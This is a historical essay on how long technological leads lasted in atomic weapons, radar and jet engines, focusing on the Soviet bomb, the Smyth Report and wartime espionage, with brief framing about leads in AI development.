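# How long technological monopolies lasted in nuclear weapons, radar and jet engines

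## What a technological lead is, and the dates in the three cases

A technological lead is the time between one party's first working device and its nearest rival's. If someone invents a better way to build artificial intelligence (AI), their lead will limit how long they can hold back to test the new systems and make them safe without losing first place. Nobody can measure that lead before the invention exists, so researchers study past inventions, for which the dates are known. The atomic bomb, radar and the jet engine are useful cases because several governments badly wanted each of them at about the same time.

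In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that surpass human intelligence, Nick Bostrom (2014) compared six military and space technologies of the twentieth century and put the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union at roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, studied the bomb alone, partly to argue that AI safety research cannot wait until someone has a lead and can use the time for it. Ord also warns against relying too heavily on this case, because the bomb came out of a total war and competing state programmes, whereas companies may well build the next such technology. He suggests that readers treat the story as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land".

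Wartime races are also unusual in how technology spreads. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, points out in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that new technologies normally spread because an inventor earns more by selling or leasing them widely than by keeping them. War weakens that motive, since a buyer may be an enemy or may pass the goods to one, but it also gives rivals a strong reason to catch up. The first effect lengthens a lead and the second shortens it, and we cannot separate them using only wartime and Cold War cases. The jet engine helps a little, because Britain sold its engines abroad soon after the war.

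### The three technologies

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a suitable nucleus, it releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. A bomb can use either uranium-235 or plutonium, which engineers call fissile material. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically, so a plant has to separate the two by their very small difference in mass. The product, which contains a higher share of uranium-235, is called enriched uranium. A nuclear reactor makes plutonium from some of its uranium-238. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium chemically, though they must take great care because of the radiation.

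Getting the material is harder than designing the weapon, at least if money is the measure. According to Ord, 60% of spending on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, went to Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee that enriched the uranium. Another 20% went to Hanford, which made the plutonium, and 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Ord adds that these figures understate the design work, because it depended on a few scientists and more money could not have produced more of them, and the plutonium bomb in particular was very difficult to design. But the general point holds for later programmes too. Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a political scientist's study of why some bomb projects fail, reports that specialists usually regard getting fissile material as the hardest step. The US Department of Energy's history, OSTI's *Nuclear Proliferation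 (1949-Present)*, likewise reports that many Manhattan Project scientists thought the bomb rested on no secret principle and that any modern industrial state could eventually build one.

Radar finds distant objects by sending out a short pulse of radio waves from a transmitter and picking up the small part that an aircraft or ship reflects back to a receiver. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance. An echo that returns after a thousandth of a second has come from an object 150 kilometres away. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing. Shorter waves allow a narrower beam from a smaller antenna, which is important for a set that has to fit inside an aircraft, but in the 1930s nobody could generate short waves with much power.

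A turbojet engine pushes an aircraft forward by throwing hot gas out behind it. Air enters at the front, a spinning compressor squeezes it, and fuel burns in it continuously. The hot gas then passes through a turbine, a wheel of blades that drives the compressor, and leaves at the rear at high speed. Anyone with an engineering education can follow the principle, but the turbine blades are difficult because they have to spin very fast in gas hot enough to weaken most metals.

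### Monopolies and quality leads

A monopoly is the period in which only one country has a working device. The clearest example is the American atomic monopoly. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, dates it from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, a span of four years and six weeks.

A country has a quality lead when its rivals already have some version of a device, but it has better ones or can make more of them. The United States kept a quality lead in atomic weapons after the Soviet test of August 1949, because one successful test did not give the Soviet Union an arsenal. Bostrom thinks the American military advantage may have remained decisive for some time. Hardly any country had a monopoly in radar, since several had working sets before the war. In 1940 the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that produced powerful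 short waves, gave Britain a quality lead over countries that already knew how to find aircraft by radio.

Quality leads are harder to date than monopolies, which end on the day a second country's device works. A quality lead shrinks gradually and may grow again when the leader brings out a better model. A report that a rival has "caught up" can mean either that the rival has built its first crude version or that it has matched the leader's best, and the two may be years apart.

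### Where the years of a lead come from

A rival can be behind because it began late or because it built slowly. Simple arithmetic separates the two:

**lead = rival's start delay + rival's build time − leader's build time**

The start delay is the time between the leader starting a full-scale programme and the rival starting one. The build time runs from the decision to build the device to its first successful test or use. The lead is the time between the two finishing dates, which equals the rival's start delay plus its build time, minus the leader's build time. This formula divides a known lead into parts that have different causes, but it is true by definition and can't predict a lead.

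Hymans supplies the numbers for the bomb. He lists 17 national projects, mostly with dates that Sonali Singh and Christopher Way had assigned, and counts from the decision to pursue the bomb to the first successful test. (His own interest is in the later projects, which have tended to take longer than the early ones.) The United States began in 1942 and needed three years. The Soviet Union began in 1945 and needed four, and Britain began in 1946 and needed six. The American lead over each was therefore:

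- Soviet Union: 3 + 4 − 3 = 4 years
- Britain: 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 years

On these figures, the Soviet Union took only one year longer than the United States to build a bomb. The other three years of the American lead came from the Soviet Union's later start. For France, which Hymans says started in 1954 and took six years, the same calculation gives a lead of 12 + 6 − 3 = 15 years, twelve of them due to the later start. A long lead is therefore poor evidence that a device is hard to copy, unless we also know when the other countries started.

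The starting dates are the weakest part of the calculation, and Hymans himself calls such data "hardly unimpeachable". Ord describes an official Soviet nuclear programme from 1939, which lost its priority when Germany invaded in 1941 and revived in 1943 with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. If the Soviet project began in 1943, the sum becomes 1 + 6 − 3. The lead is still four years, because it depends only on the test dates, but one year now comes from a late start and three from slower building. The later date probably makes the fairer comparison, because the count also leaves out a small American programme that existed before 1942. By Ord's figures, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before.

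An early start does little by itself to produce a technological lead. The German war office had a secret nuclear project by the end of April 1939, more than three years before the full American effort began. Germany therefore has a negative start delay, but it never finished a bomb.

### The first dates

Ord gives a table of first dates for three weapons, adapted from Bostrom's longer one. The weapons are the fission bomb, the much more powerful fusion or hydrogen bomb, which joins light nuclei together, and the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another. The table below lists those dates in order of arrival and adds a milestone each for radar and the turbojet.

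| Milestone | First | Second | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb tested | United States 1945 | Soviet Union 1949 | Britain 1952, France 1960, China 1964 |
| Fusion bomb tested | United States 1952 | Soviet Union 1953 or 1955 | Britain 1957, China 1967, France 1968 |
| ICBM deployed | United States 1959 | Soviet Union 1960 | Britain 1968, China 1971, France 1985 |
| Pulsed radar detects a ship or aircraft | United States 1934 | Britain and Germany 1935 | Soviet Union 1937 |
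| Turbojet aircraft flies | Germany 1939 | Britain 1941 | United States 1942, Japan 1945, Soviet Union 1946 |

A country that was ahead in one technology was not necessarily ahead in the next. France tested a fission bomb more than four years before China, but China tested a fusion bomb 14 months before France. Also, not every date marks an invention. Britain bought its 1968 missile, the Polaris, from the United States, so that date does not show how long British engineers would have needed to build one.

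The dates also depend on the milestone, as the missile row shows. Bostrom counts only deployed missiles with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres. By that measure the United States was first by less than three months: the US Air Force deployed three Atlas D missiles in California on 31 October 1959, according to the National Park Service, and a Soviet decree took the R-7 into service on 20 January 1960. If the milestone is a successful flight, the Soviet Union was first by about 15 months. An R-7 reached its target area in Kamchatka on 21 August 1957, at the fourth attempt, according to *The first soviet intercontinental ballistic rocket R-7 launched*, from Russia's Presidential Library. The first successful Atlas flight listed in the Hilltop Times' *Golden anniversary of ICBMs* (2009) covered 6,350 miles in November 1958. The first launches, successful or not, were only weeks apart. The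 Federation of American Scientists dates the R-7's to 15 May 1957, and Atlas flight tests began in June.

The fusion row has a similar problem. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that used fusion but got most of its energy from fission, and in November 1955 it tested what OSTI calls its first "true" thermonuclear weapon. Bostrom and Ord both enter 1953 and explain the difficulty in a note. But Bostrom's gap of 36 months fits only the later test, because the American test took place in November 1952. With the 1953 test, the gap would be nine months, a quarter as long. The date of a first fission bomb can also be disputed. Bostrom dates North Korea's to 2006, while Hymans, who judges that test a failure, dates it to 2009.

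Bostrom left radar out of his comparison because he could not find figures he trusted for the gaps in months. He noted only that at least two countries were using it within a couple of years of its introduction. The gap for pulsed radar was about six months, from an American trial in December 1934 to a British one in June 1935. Germany's Heinkel He 178 jet flew in August 1939, almost 21 months before Britain's Gloster E.28/39 flew in May 1941. The lead in jets would be very small if measured by other milestones. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran their first engines on the ground in 1937, and both countries sent jet fighters into action in July 1944.

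Gordin notes the same ambiguity in forecasts of the Soviet bomb, where "having" it could mean anything from a working reactor to a stockpile with aircraft or missiles to deliver it. For the question about AI, the relevant milestone is when a rival's version becomes good enough to put pressure on the leader. A first bomb test came close to that, because the other side then knew that more bombs would follow. A single experimental jet created much less pressure, and the He 178 never went into production.

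## What Hiroshima and the Smyth Report told other governments

By Hymans's dates, the Soviet Union's later start accounts for three of the four years of the American lead. The German invasion explains part of that delay, and doubt about feasibility explains another part. Until August 1945, no government could be sure whether it could afford an atomic bomb or whether the work would take years or decades. After Hiroshima was destroyed on 6 August, every government knew that a large industrial state could build one within a few years. This was feasibility information, meaning knowledge that something can be done but not of how to do it.

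### Bidding without knowing the price

Ord counts the bomb's feasibility among its most important secrets, although it amounts to a single bit of information. He compares the decision to build a bomb to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and the losers get nothing. A government that commits too little money, or too few scientists and factories, loses what it committed and still has no weapon. Before 1945, it also had to decide without knowing the cost to within a factor of ten.

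An illustrative example with invented numbers shows what certainty does to the decision. Suppose a bomb is worth 10 units to a government and a full programme costs 2. The government's advisers think the programme has a 10% chance of success. Then another country explodes a bomb. This doesn't guarantee that the government's own engineers can build one, so suppose the advisers now say 80%. The expected gain from starting is:

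- before the explosion: 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1
- after the explosion: 0.8 × 10 − 2 = +6

The programme has turned from a bad bet into a good one, even though the engineers know no more about how to build a bomb than they did before. It breaks even at a 20% chance of success.

A bomb can also become more valuable to a government once a rival has one. If its value rose from 10 to 30 while the chance of success stayed at 10%, the expected gain would be 3 − 2 = +1, and the government would start anyway. Hiroshima changed both the value of a bomb to the Soviet Union and the estimated chance of building one successfully. A rush to build after August 1945 therefore does not by itself prove that doubt had held the Soviet leaders back.

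Doubt did not hold every government back, either. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, notes that four governments made a decision about the bomb during the war. Britain and the United States chose to build it, the Soviet Union set up a research project, and Germany in effect decided against it. The British relied on the MAUD report of July 1941, in which a committee of physicists estimated that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. The United States could bear a failed project more easily than any other country. It went ahead mainly on pen-and-paper calculations, before anyone had achieved a chain reaction, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023).

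### The silence of the journals

Years before Hiroshima, the Americans' own secrecy gave other countries a clue to their project. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, persuaded several colleagues in the United States not to publish their results, and the government later blocked such papers systematically. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed the effect when nobody in the American journals responded to a paper he had published in one of them. The editors had printed it because they feared that a refusal would reveal secret work. The story appears in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*.

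Flerov correctly took the silence as the best sign of intense work abroad. "The stamp of silence has been laid on this question," he wrote to a fellow scientist with government connections. When this had no result, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942. According to Ord, the Soviets discovered in 1940 that names had vanished from the journals. Barak writes that physicists in Germany and Japan noticed the missing names too.

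The Americans' silence was weaker evidence than a bomb, because it showed only that they thought the subject worth hiding, not that they would succeed. In his letter to Stalin, Flerov complained that the main argument against a uranium project was "It would be too good if the problem could be solved." Stalin approved a small project on 28 September 1942, but Holloway connects the decision with intelligence about German work and with advice from the physicist Abram Ioffe.

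Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, later faced the same problem as the editors when Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, asked the United States for eight tons of uranium oxide and eight tons of uranium salts under the wartime aid programme. Agreeing would help a possible rival, but refusing would reveal Groves's own interest in uranium. He sent a thousand pounds of salts and two pounds of metal. Schweber and colleagues note that the shipment helped Kurchatov with his experiments and misled nobody, since Stalin already knew about the American project.

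### From a laboratory to a crash programme

Soviet leaders had much better evidence than the absence of fission papers from journals. A spy in London passed on the MAUD report, which reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, and more intelligence followed throughout the war. Soviet leaders did nothing with the report at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in three years could not stop it. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who recalled that Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the country into huge spending on "work which had no future".

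The Soviet project remained small until the end of the war. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that it had about a thousand people in early 1945, perhaps fewer, roughly as many as the German project. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for about 400 more, including support staff. Germany had already surrendered, so if the war against it had been the only obstacle, they could have asked for many more.

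On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree setting up a Special Committee of nine under Beria. Kramer published a translation in *Documenting the Early Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program*. Only two of the members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were scientists. The decree also created the First Main Directorate to run the laboratories and factories. The committee had its own account at the State Bank and could decide how much money, labour and material the directorate needed. The state planning agency had to create a department to supply the directorate, and no other organisation could interfere in the directorate's work or ask about it. The decree also called for a search for uranium at home and abroad and for more spying on foreign bomb work.

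In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to spare any expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb project, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. Hiroshima had proved that a bomb worked, but Kapitsa still objected to the cost. According to Kramer, he wrote to Stalin in November 1945 that Beria's approach was "beyond our means and will take a long time", and asked to leave. He wanted a methodical, well-planned programme, which he thought would be cheaper and quicker.

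The record doesn't fully show whether the Soviet project changed because the bomb had been proven to work or because of the new American threat. Stalin had known for years that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and his spies had told him to expect a test in July 1945. He could not know in advance whether the test would succeed or how destructive the weapon would be. He may have learned some of this before Hiroshima. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman told him that the United States had a new weapon of unusual power, and three Soviet officials who were there later recalled Stalin saying that the Soviet project would have to speed up. Holloway thinks that Hiroshima still came as a shock, because the bomb was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected and the Americans had used it on a city. He also reports that Stalin feared the United States would use its monopoly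 to shape the peace.

The leader's success ended the follower's delay in starting its own project. The Americans could not have used the bomb in war and also kept secret that it worked. Every later project had the same advantage of knowing that a bomb could work, including the one in the 1960s in which the Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists to design a bomb from public sources.

### The German physicists at Farm Hall

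Secret recordings show how German scientists reacted when they first heard that an atomic bomb was possible. From July 1945 to January 1946 Britain held ten of them, most of whom had worked on uranium during the war, at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded their conversations. On the evening of 6 August a British officer told Otto Hahn, the discoverer of fission, about Hiroshima, and Hahn told the others at dinner. In GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, Hahn says he had not thought a bomb would be possible for another twenty years. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent scientist in the German project, did not believe the news. He suggested that some "dilettante in America" had fooled the authorities, according to excerpts in Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics*. The group accepted the news only after the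 official BBC announcement at nine o'clock.

The German physicists had believed that a bomb was possible, but not that anyone could produce enough material for one during the war. Heisenberg recalled that in the spring of 1942 they had given a minister "absolutely definite proof that it could be done", and the chemist Paul Harteck said that they had known it was possible with enough material. In June 1942 they told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had, and Germany gave up the attempt. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg admitted that they would not have had the "moral courage" that spring to ask for 120,000 men. Erich Bagge, another of the physicists, said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, "all physicists would have had their heads cut off". A scientist facing such a penalty would need to be very confident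 of success before advising the government to try.

Heisenberg also had a poor idea of how much uranium a bomb needed. He told Hahn that night that he had never worked it out, because he had never believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235, and then he tried to. If each fission releases two neutrons that cause two more fissions, about 80 doublings will split all the atoms in a kilogram. He assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between fissions, and he wanted the lump to be big enough to contain a neutron that took 80 such steps in random directions. Distance in a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so he got a radius of 6 × √80, or about 54 centimetres. He put the weight at about a ton. As Bernstein and Cassidy show, a sphere of that size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry, and the method was also wrong, because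 a chain reaction can grow in a much smaller lump as long as the neutrons cause new fissions faster than they escape.

By 14 August, eight days after the news, Heisenberg had presented the outline of a proper calculation to his colleagues. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he had done it during the war. The journalist Thomas Powers has argued that Heisenberg knew the answer and hid it to keep the bomb from Hitler, which Bernstein and Cassidy call absurd. The prisoners had reasons to tell a flattering story about their failure, and they developed one in the days that followed. Their disbelief at dinner is better evidence because it came before they had anything to explain. Heisenberg's work at Farm Hall shows how quickly a good physicist could correct an error once he knew that an answer existed. But the calculation was a very small part of making a bomb, and Germany had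 lost the war and could not build one.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, which revealed much more than the fact that the bomb worked. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had written it at Groves's request. Smyth argues in the preface that citizens in a democracy are responsible for their nation's policy and have to be informed, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain the subject to them. Groves had a different purpose. Thousands of scientists would soon go home and talk, and Ord explains that a single official account let Groves draw a hard line between what they were free to discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing.

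Smyth described how the Americans had separated uranium isotopes, built reactors and made plutonium. He left out implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives, and other important technical details. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) that concern for secrecy shaped every part of the book, even the title. Smyth sent his draft about Los Alamos, the most secret site, to its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, as early as February 1945.

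The Soviet government quickly had the book translated. The first American edition said that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which some fission products absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction, had nearly prevented the reactors at Hanford from operating. Groves's staff had second thoughts, and the edition that Princeton University Press published in September omitted the sentence. The Russian translation otherwise followed the Princeton edition but included the sentence word for word, as the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed in 1948. Someone on the Soviet side had compared the two editions and could see that the Americans regretted publishing the sentence. Ord believes that the deletion alerted Soviet scientists to the importance of the problem.

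How much the Smyth Report helped other countries depended on what they didn't already know. Groves thought the valuable secrets were technical details, and that reporters would soon learn the general picture anyway. His critics thought the general picture was the valuable part, because a country that knew which methods had worked could find the details for itself. Szilard complained that Smyth had shown other nations the road they would "have to travel". Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. In his account, Soviet engineers used the book as a guide to isotope separation, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for the thousands of people new to the field.

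Ord disagrees, at least about the Soviet Union. He thinks the Smyth Report would have helped many countries greatly, but Soviet spies had already supplied much of its contents, so it mainly confirmed their sometimes unreliable reports. That confirmation was probably worth more than Ord's wording suggests, because Beria feared a trap.

The two views are more compatible than they first appear. Only Beria and Kurchatov could see all the stolen material, as Schweber and colleagues describe, and Kurchatov could not tell his own scientists where his best ideas came from. The Smyth Report contained little that was new to him, but the project could give it to thousands of engineers who could not be shown secret intelligence. For those in the factories, it may have been the first clear account of the whole process. Nobody has estimated how many months, if any, the report saved. Barton Bernstein, one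 of the historians in the symposium, warns that it remains unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb, because too much of the Soviet record is still secret.

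## Soviet espionage and the time it saved

By the time the Smyth Report came out in August 1945, Soviet spies had been sending Moscow material about the British and American bomb for almost four years. The material included much that the report left out, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the American plutonium bomb. The American monopoly would probably have lasted longer without the spies. Estimates of how much longer range from hardly at all to about three years, and the answer depends on whether the stolen information concerned the steps that were delaying the Soviet project.

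### What the spies sent

In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant, gave the Soviets the first important document, a summary of the MAUD report. He was private secretary to a minister with access to secret war files. Ord notes that the Soviets had it about as early as the American scientists did, because the head of the American uranium committee had filed his copy away without showing it to the scientists.

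Kurchatov first saw the report in the autumn of 1942. He concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought, according to Holloway's interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* links the intelligence reports to a change in how the Kremlin saw nuclear science, which for the first time had an explicit practical purpose.

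Two pieces of news that reached Kurchatov in March 1943, possibly from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, were even more valuable. One was that a reactor could run on natural uranium. A reactor needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Soviet physicists had assumed that the uranium and moderator would be evenly mixed, and in 1940 they calculated that this would require enriched uranium, which they could not make. When they heard that the British and Americans were working with natural uranium, they tried uneven arrangements and almost immediately found one for themselves that would work.

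Spies also reported that a reactor would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Soviet scientists had missed this, although American physicists had published a strong hint in the *Physical Review* in 1940, when they announced the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. The article helped the Soviet project only three years later, after the spies' reports had shown why it mattered.

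Information about the bomb itself came mostly from Los Alamos. Fuchs, a German refugee, had joined the British project in 1941 and moved to Los Alamos with a British team in August 1944. Theodore Hall was one of the youngest physicists there, and David Greenglass was a machinist who worked on parts of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs and Hall each reported that plutonium would not work in the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of fissile material into another, and that it needed implosion instead. Soviet physicists could not yet have discovered this themselves, because they had no plutonium to measure.

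Historians disagree about how much detail the spies supplied. Gordin told the Carnegie Council (2010) that Fuchs and Hall gave only the basic idea of implosion, without dimensions or formulas, and that the Soviets had to work out the rest. This may be true of their early reports, but Fuchs later sent much more. Carnegie Quarterly, citing Holloway, reports that he sent a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions. Ord also describes an October 1945 report from Fuchs as very detailed.

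The number of pages the spies supplied is just as uncertain. Kurchatov mentioned about 3,000 pages in the latest batch he had reviewed in 1944, and another Soviet official later put the total at 10,000. Gordin counts about 1,000 pages of "very pertinent" material. Gordin's count and the 10,000 total could both be right if most of the pages were repetition or background.

### How Kurchatov used it

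Since Kurchatov could not reveal his sources, he proposed promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and his colleagues did the work themselves. They admired his scientific intuition, and some believed another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Gordin explains that only the heads of very large laboratories and their deputies could read any of the stolen material, and they had to sign a promise not to spread it. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos, saw some of it. When the story came out around the end of the Soviet Union, physicists who thought they had solved a problem on their own learned that Khariton had already known the answer.

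The Soviets used the stolen information slowly, partly because they feared a trap. Khariton's team had to check everything in Fuchs's description of the bomb, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. Schweber and colleagues add that separate teams, built around German scientists, worked in parallel to test whether the stolen data was right. But Kurchatov wrote that espionage let the project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Both accounts can be true, because checking an answer usually takes less time than finding one, and the Soviets did not have to explore every route that the Americans had tried and abandoned.

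Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb allows a rough comparison between research with and without stolen material. In 1948 Fuchs passed on ideas from a conference held at Los Alamos two years earlier. The Soviet leadership gave them to a group under Yakov Zeldovich but not to one under Igor Tamm, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. The American ideas were misleading. Sakharov, apparently without help from intelligence, thought of a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. Stolen research can therefore include the leading country's mistakes. The material on the plutonium bomb was much safer to rely on, because the Americans had already exploded two of them.

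### Why the first Soviet bomb was a copy

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. The Soviet bomb was probably not an exact copy, since reproducing every part would have cost more than adapting the design to what Soviet factories could make.

A proven design was also safer for the scientists. Soviet physicists used to say that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, and that after it succeeded he crossed out "Execution" and wrote in "Hero of Socialist Labor". Holloway doubts the list existed, but he thinks the story shows how much the scientists believed they had at stake. Beria didn't trust them. Shortly after the test, he asked a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 whether this one had looked the same.

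The copied design could not save much time while the Soviets had no plutonium to put in it. Kurchatov had at first promised bombs for 1947. The reactor that made the plutonium began working only in June 1948, and technical problems then forced a shutdown. The first test surprised Washington in 1949, two years later than the Soviets had planned.

Highly enriched uranium took even longer, and the Soviet Union had none until 1951. Holloway says that if it had come sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been the simpler uranium type. Plutonium, which the spies had told the Soviets about, was therefore the only route that could give them a bomb in 1949.

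Espionage also helped the Soviets with their shortage of uranium ore, which the United States and Britain were making worse by buying up the world's supply. A country that knows about plutonium can make a bomb without enriching uranium. In 1943 the Soviet Union had only a couple of tonnes of uranium. A graphite reactor needs about 50 tonnes, but a heavy-water reactor needs only one or two, and after that year's intelligence reports the Soviets began to build heavy-water plants. They also learned of the Western purchases, probably from the British diplomat Donald Maclean in February 1945. Knowing about plutonium and heavy water reduced the amount of uranium they needed to get started, but they still needed ore to make bombs. The American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium for several bombs.

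### Why secrecy failed

Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money. According to Ord, they had more success appealing to "higher feelings" such as the good of the world, and even offers to pay spies for their time often disgusted them. Communism was popular enough among students and workers to provide many candidates. One former student estimated that about 150 people at Cambridge belonged to communist cells.

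It was hard to identify the few who would spy. Groves later blamed the British for failing to identify Fuchs, who had been in what he called "continuous contact" with Soviet intelligence since he began work on the British bomb. But a Fortune article (2023) on his declassified file reports that MI5, the British security service, had no reliable evidence at the time that he was a communist. It knew only that he opposed the Nazis, which in wartime was a reason to trust him.

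The Soviet Union was also an ally, and the United States was sending it huge quantities of goods and industrial information under Lend-Lease, the wartime aid programme. The Soviets called their stolen material "Super Lend-Lease" and flew it out from the airfield used for Lend-Lease shipments. A scientist who believed in the alliance could justify spying to himself as an extension of his government's existing policy.

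The project's secrecy rules served mainly to hide the bomb from Germany and Japan, and its cost from Congress. They kept the project secret from American politicians more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Schweber and colleagues point out that Stalin had known about the American bomb project for longer than Truman, who was a senator until January 1945 and then vice-president.

No single organisation was responsible for catching spies. The US Army guarded the project, the FBI watched American communists, and the Americans relied on Britain to check the British team. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that American officials knew by early 1944 that information was leaking, but not how much or what. Some of the answers were in coded Soviet telegrams, which American codebreakers began to read, in part, only in 1949. The Soviet Union had already tested its bomb when British police arrested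 Fuchs in February 1950. Investigators traced Greenglass through Fuchs's courier by June.

Historians have continued to identify Soviet spies. The Soviets had recruited George Koval, an American living in their country, by 1939. He became a radiation officer at Oak Ridge in 1944 and passed on details of a component of the plutonium bomb. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) identified Oscar Seborer as a fourth Soviet source at Los Alamos, after Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass. Seborer, an army technician trained in electrical engineering, worked there from 1944 to 1946 and helped to monitor the first bomb test. He left for the Soviet bloc with members of his family in 1951.

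The evidence about what Seborer stole is thin. In 1955 a lawyer who had acted as a go-between wrote beside Seborer's name that he had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", showed the paper to a friend who was an FBI informant, and burned it. The lawyer had good reason to know that Seborer was a spy, but may not have understood what the material was worth. Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of its wartime spies.

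Klehr and Haynes also explain that one spy on Ord's list, code-named Perseus, never existed. Memoirs by Soviet intelligence officers in the early 1990s had described him as an unidentified physicist at Los Alamos. According to Klehr and Haynes, Soviet or Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed. Ord's list credits Perseus with 237 summaries of secret papers in the spring of 1943, but if these reached Moscow, someone else sent them.

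The more recently identified spies did not necessarily add to the time saved, since a second description of the same component is much less useful than the first. But Soviets who feared a trap could compare reports from sources who did not know of one another, and so trust the reports sooner.

### How long the monopoly would have lasted without spies

Three estimates put a figure on the time saved. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway's book gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate for a Soviet bomb without intelligence about the American one. The historian Richard Rhodes thinks that the spies saved two years. Ord, who cites Rhodes, reports that the usual estimate is one to two years and adds that nobody can know for sure. The actual monopoly lasted four years, so the estimates imply these lengths without spying:

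- Ord: 4 + 1 or 4 + 2 = 5 or 6 years
- Rhodes: 4 + 2 = 6 years
- Holloway: 1951 − 1945 or 1952 − 1945 = 6 or 7 years

On these figures, the spies shortened the monopoly by between 20% and about 43%. They did this almost entirely by helping the Soviets build the bomb faster, since Stalin ordered the full-scale programme only after Hiroshima.

Gordin is more sceptical. He thinks espionage mattered less than people tend to believe, because so much information was public, and he doubts that it saved any time when Soviet scientists had to recheck everything. In his view, it reduced their uncertainty. He gives no alternative date, and in his reply to Schweber and colleagues he says that he resists counterfactual reasoning altogether. But his doubt that the spies saved time also depends on what would have happened without them. Reducing uncertainty should save some time too, if it stops people from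 working on methods that fail. Mark Kramer, a Harvard historian of the Cold War, says in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* that espionage steered Soviet scientists away from false leads and helped them much more than they were willing to admit.

How much time a stolen design saves depends on how long the rest of the project takes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that making the plutonium takes four years and designing the bomb takes three, and that separate teams do the two jobs at the same time. The bomb will take four years, even if spies cut the design work to one year, because the designers have to wait for the plutonium. If the design would have taken five years without spies, the same information would shorten the project from five years to four.

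Espionage saved the Soviet project less time than the popular story of a stolen bomb suggests, because Moscow had a detailed description of the bomb by the end of 1945 but had to wait more than three years for the plutonium. Without Fuchs and Hall, though, Soviet physicists might not have discovered that the simple design would not work with plutonium until they had made some of their own. The Americans found this out in the summer of 1944 and, with some of the best scientists in the world, needed about another year to test an implosion bomb. If the Soviets had started that work in the second half of 1948, they could have tested a bomb in late 1949 at the earliest, and more probably in 1950 or 1951. The delay might have been shorter, because a small experimental reactor was running from December 1946 and could have given them a little plutonium to study. They would also have known what to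 look for, because Georgy Flerov had helped to discover spontaneous fission, which causes the problem.

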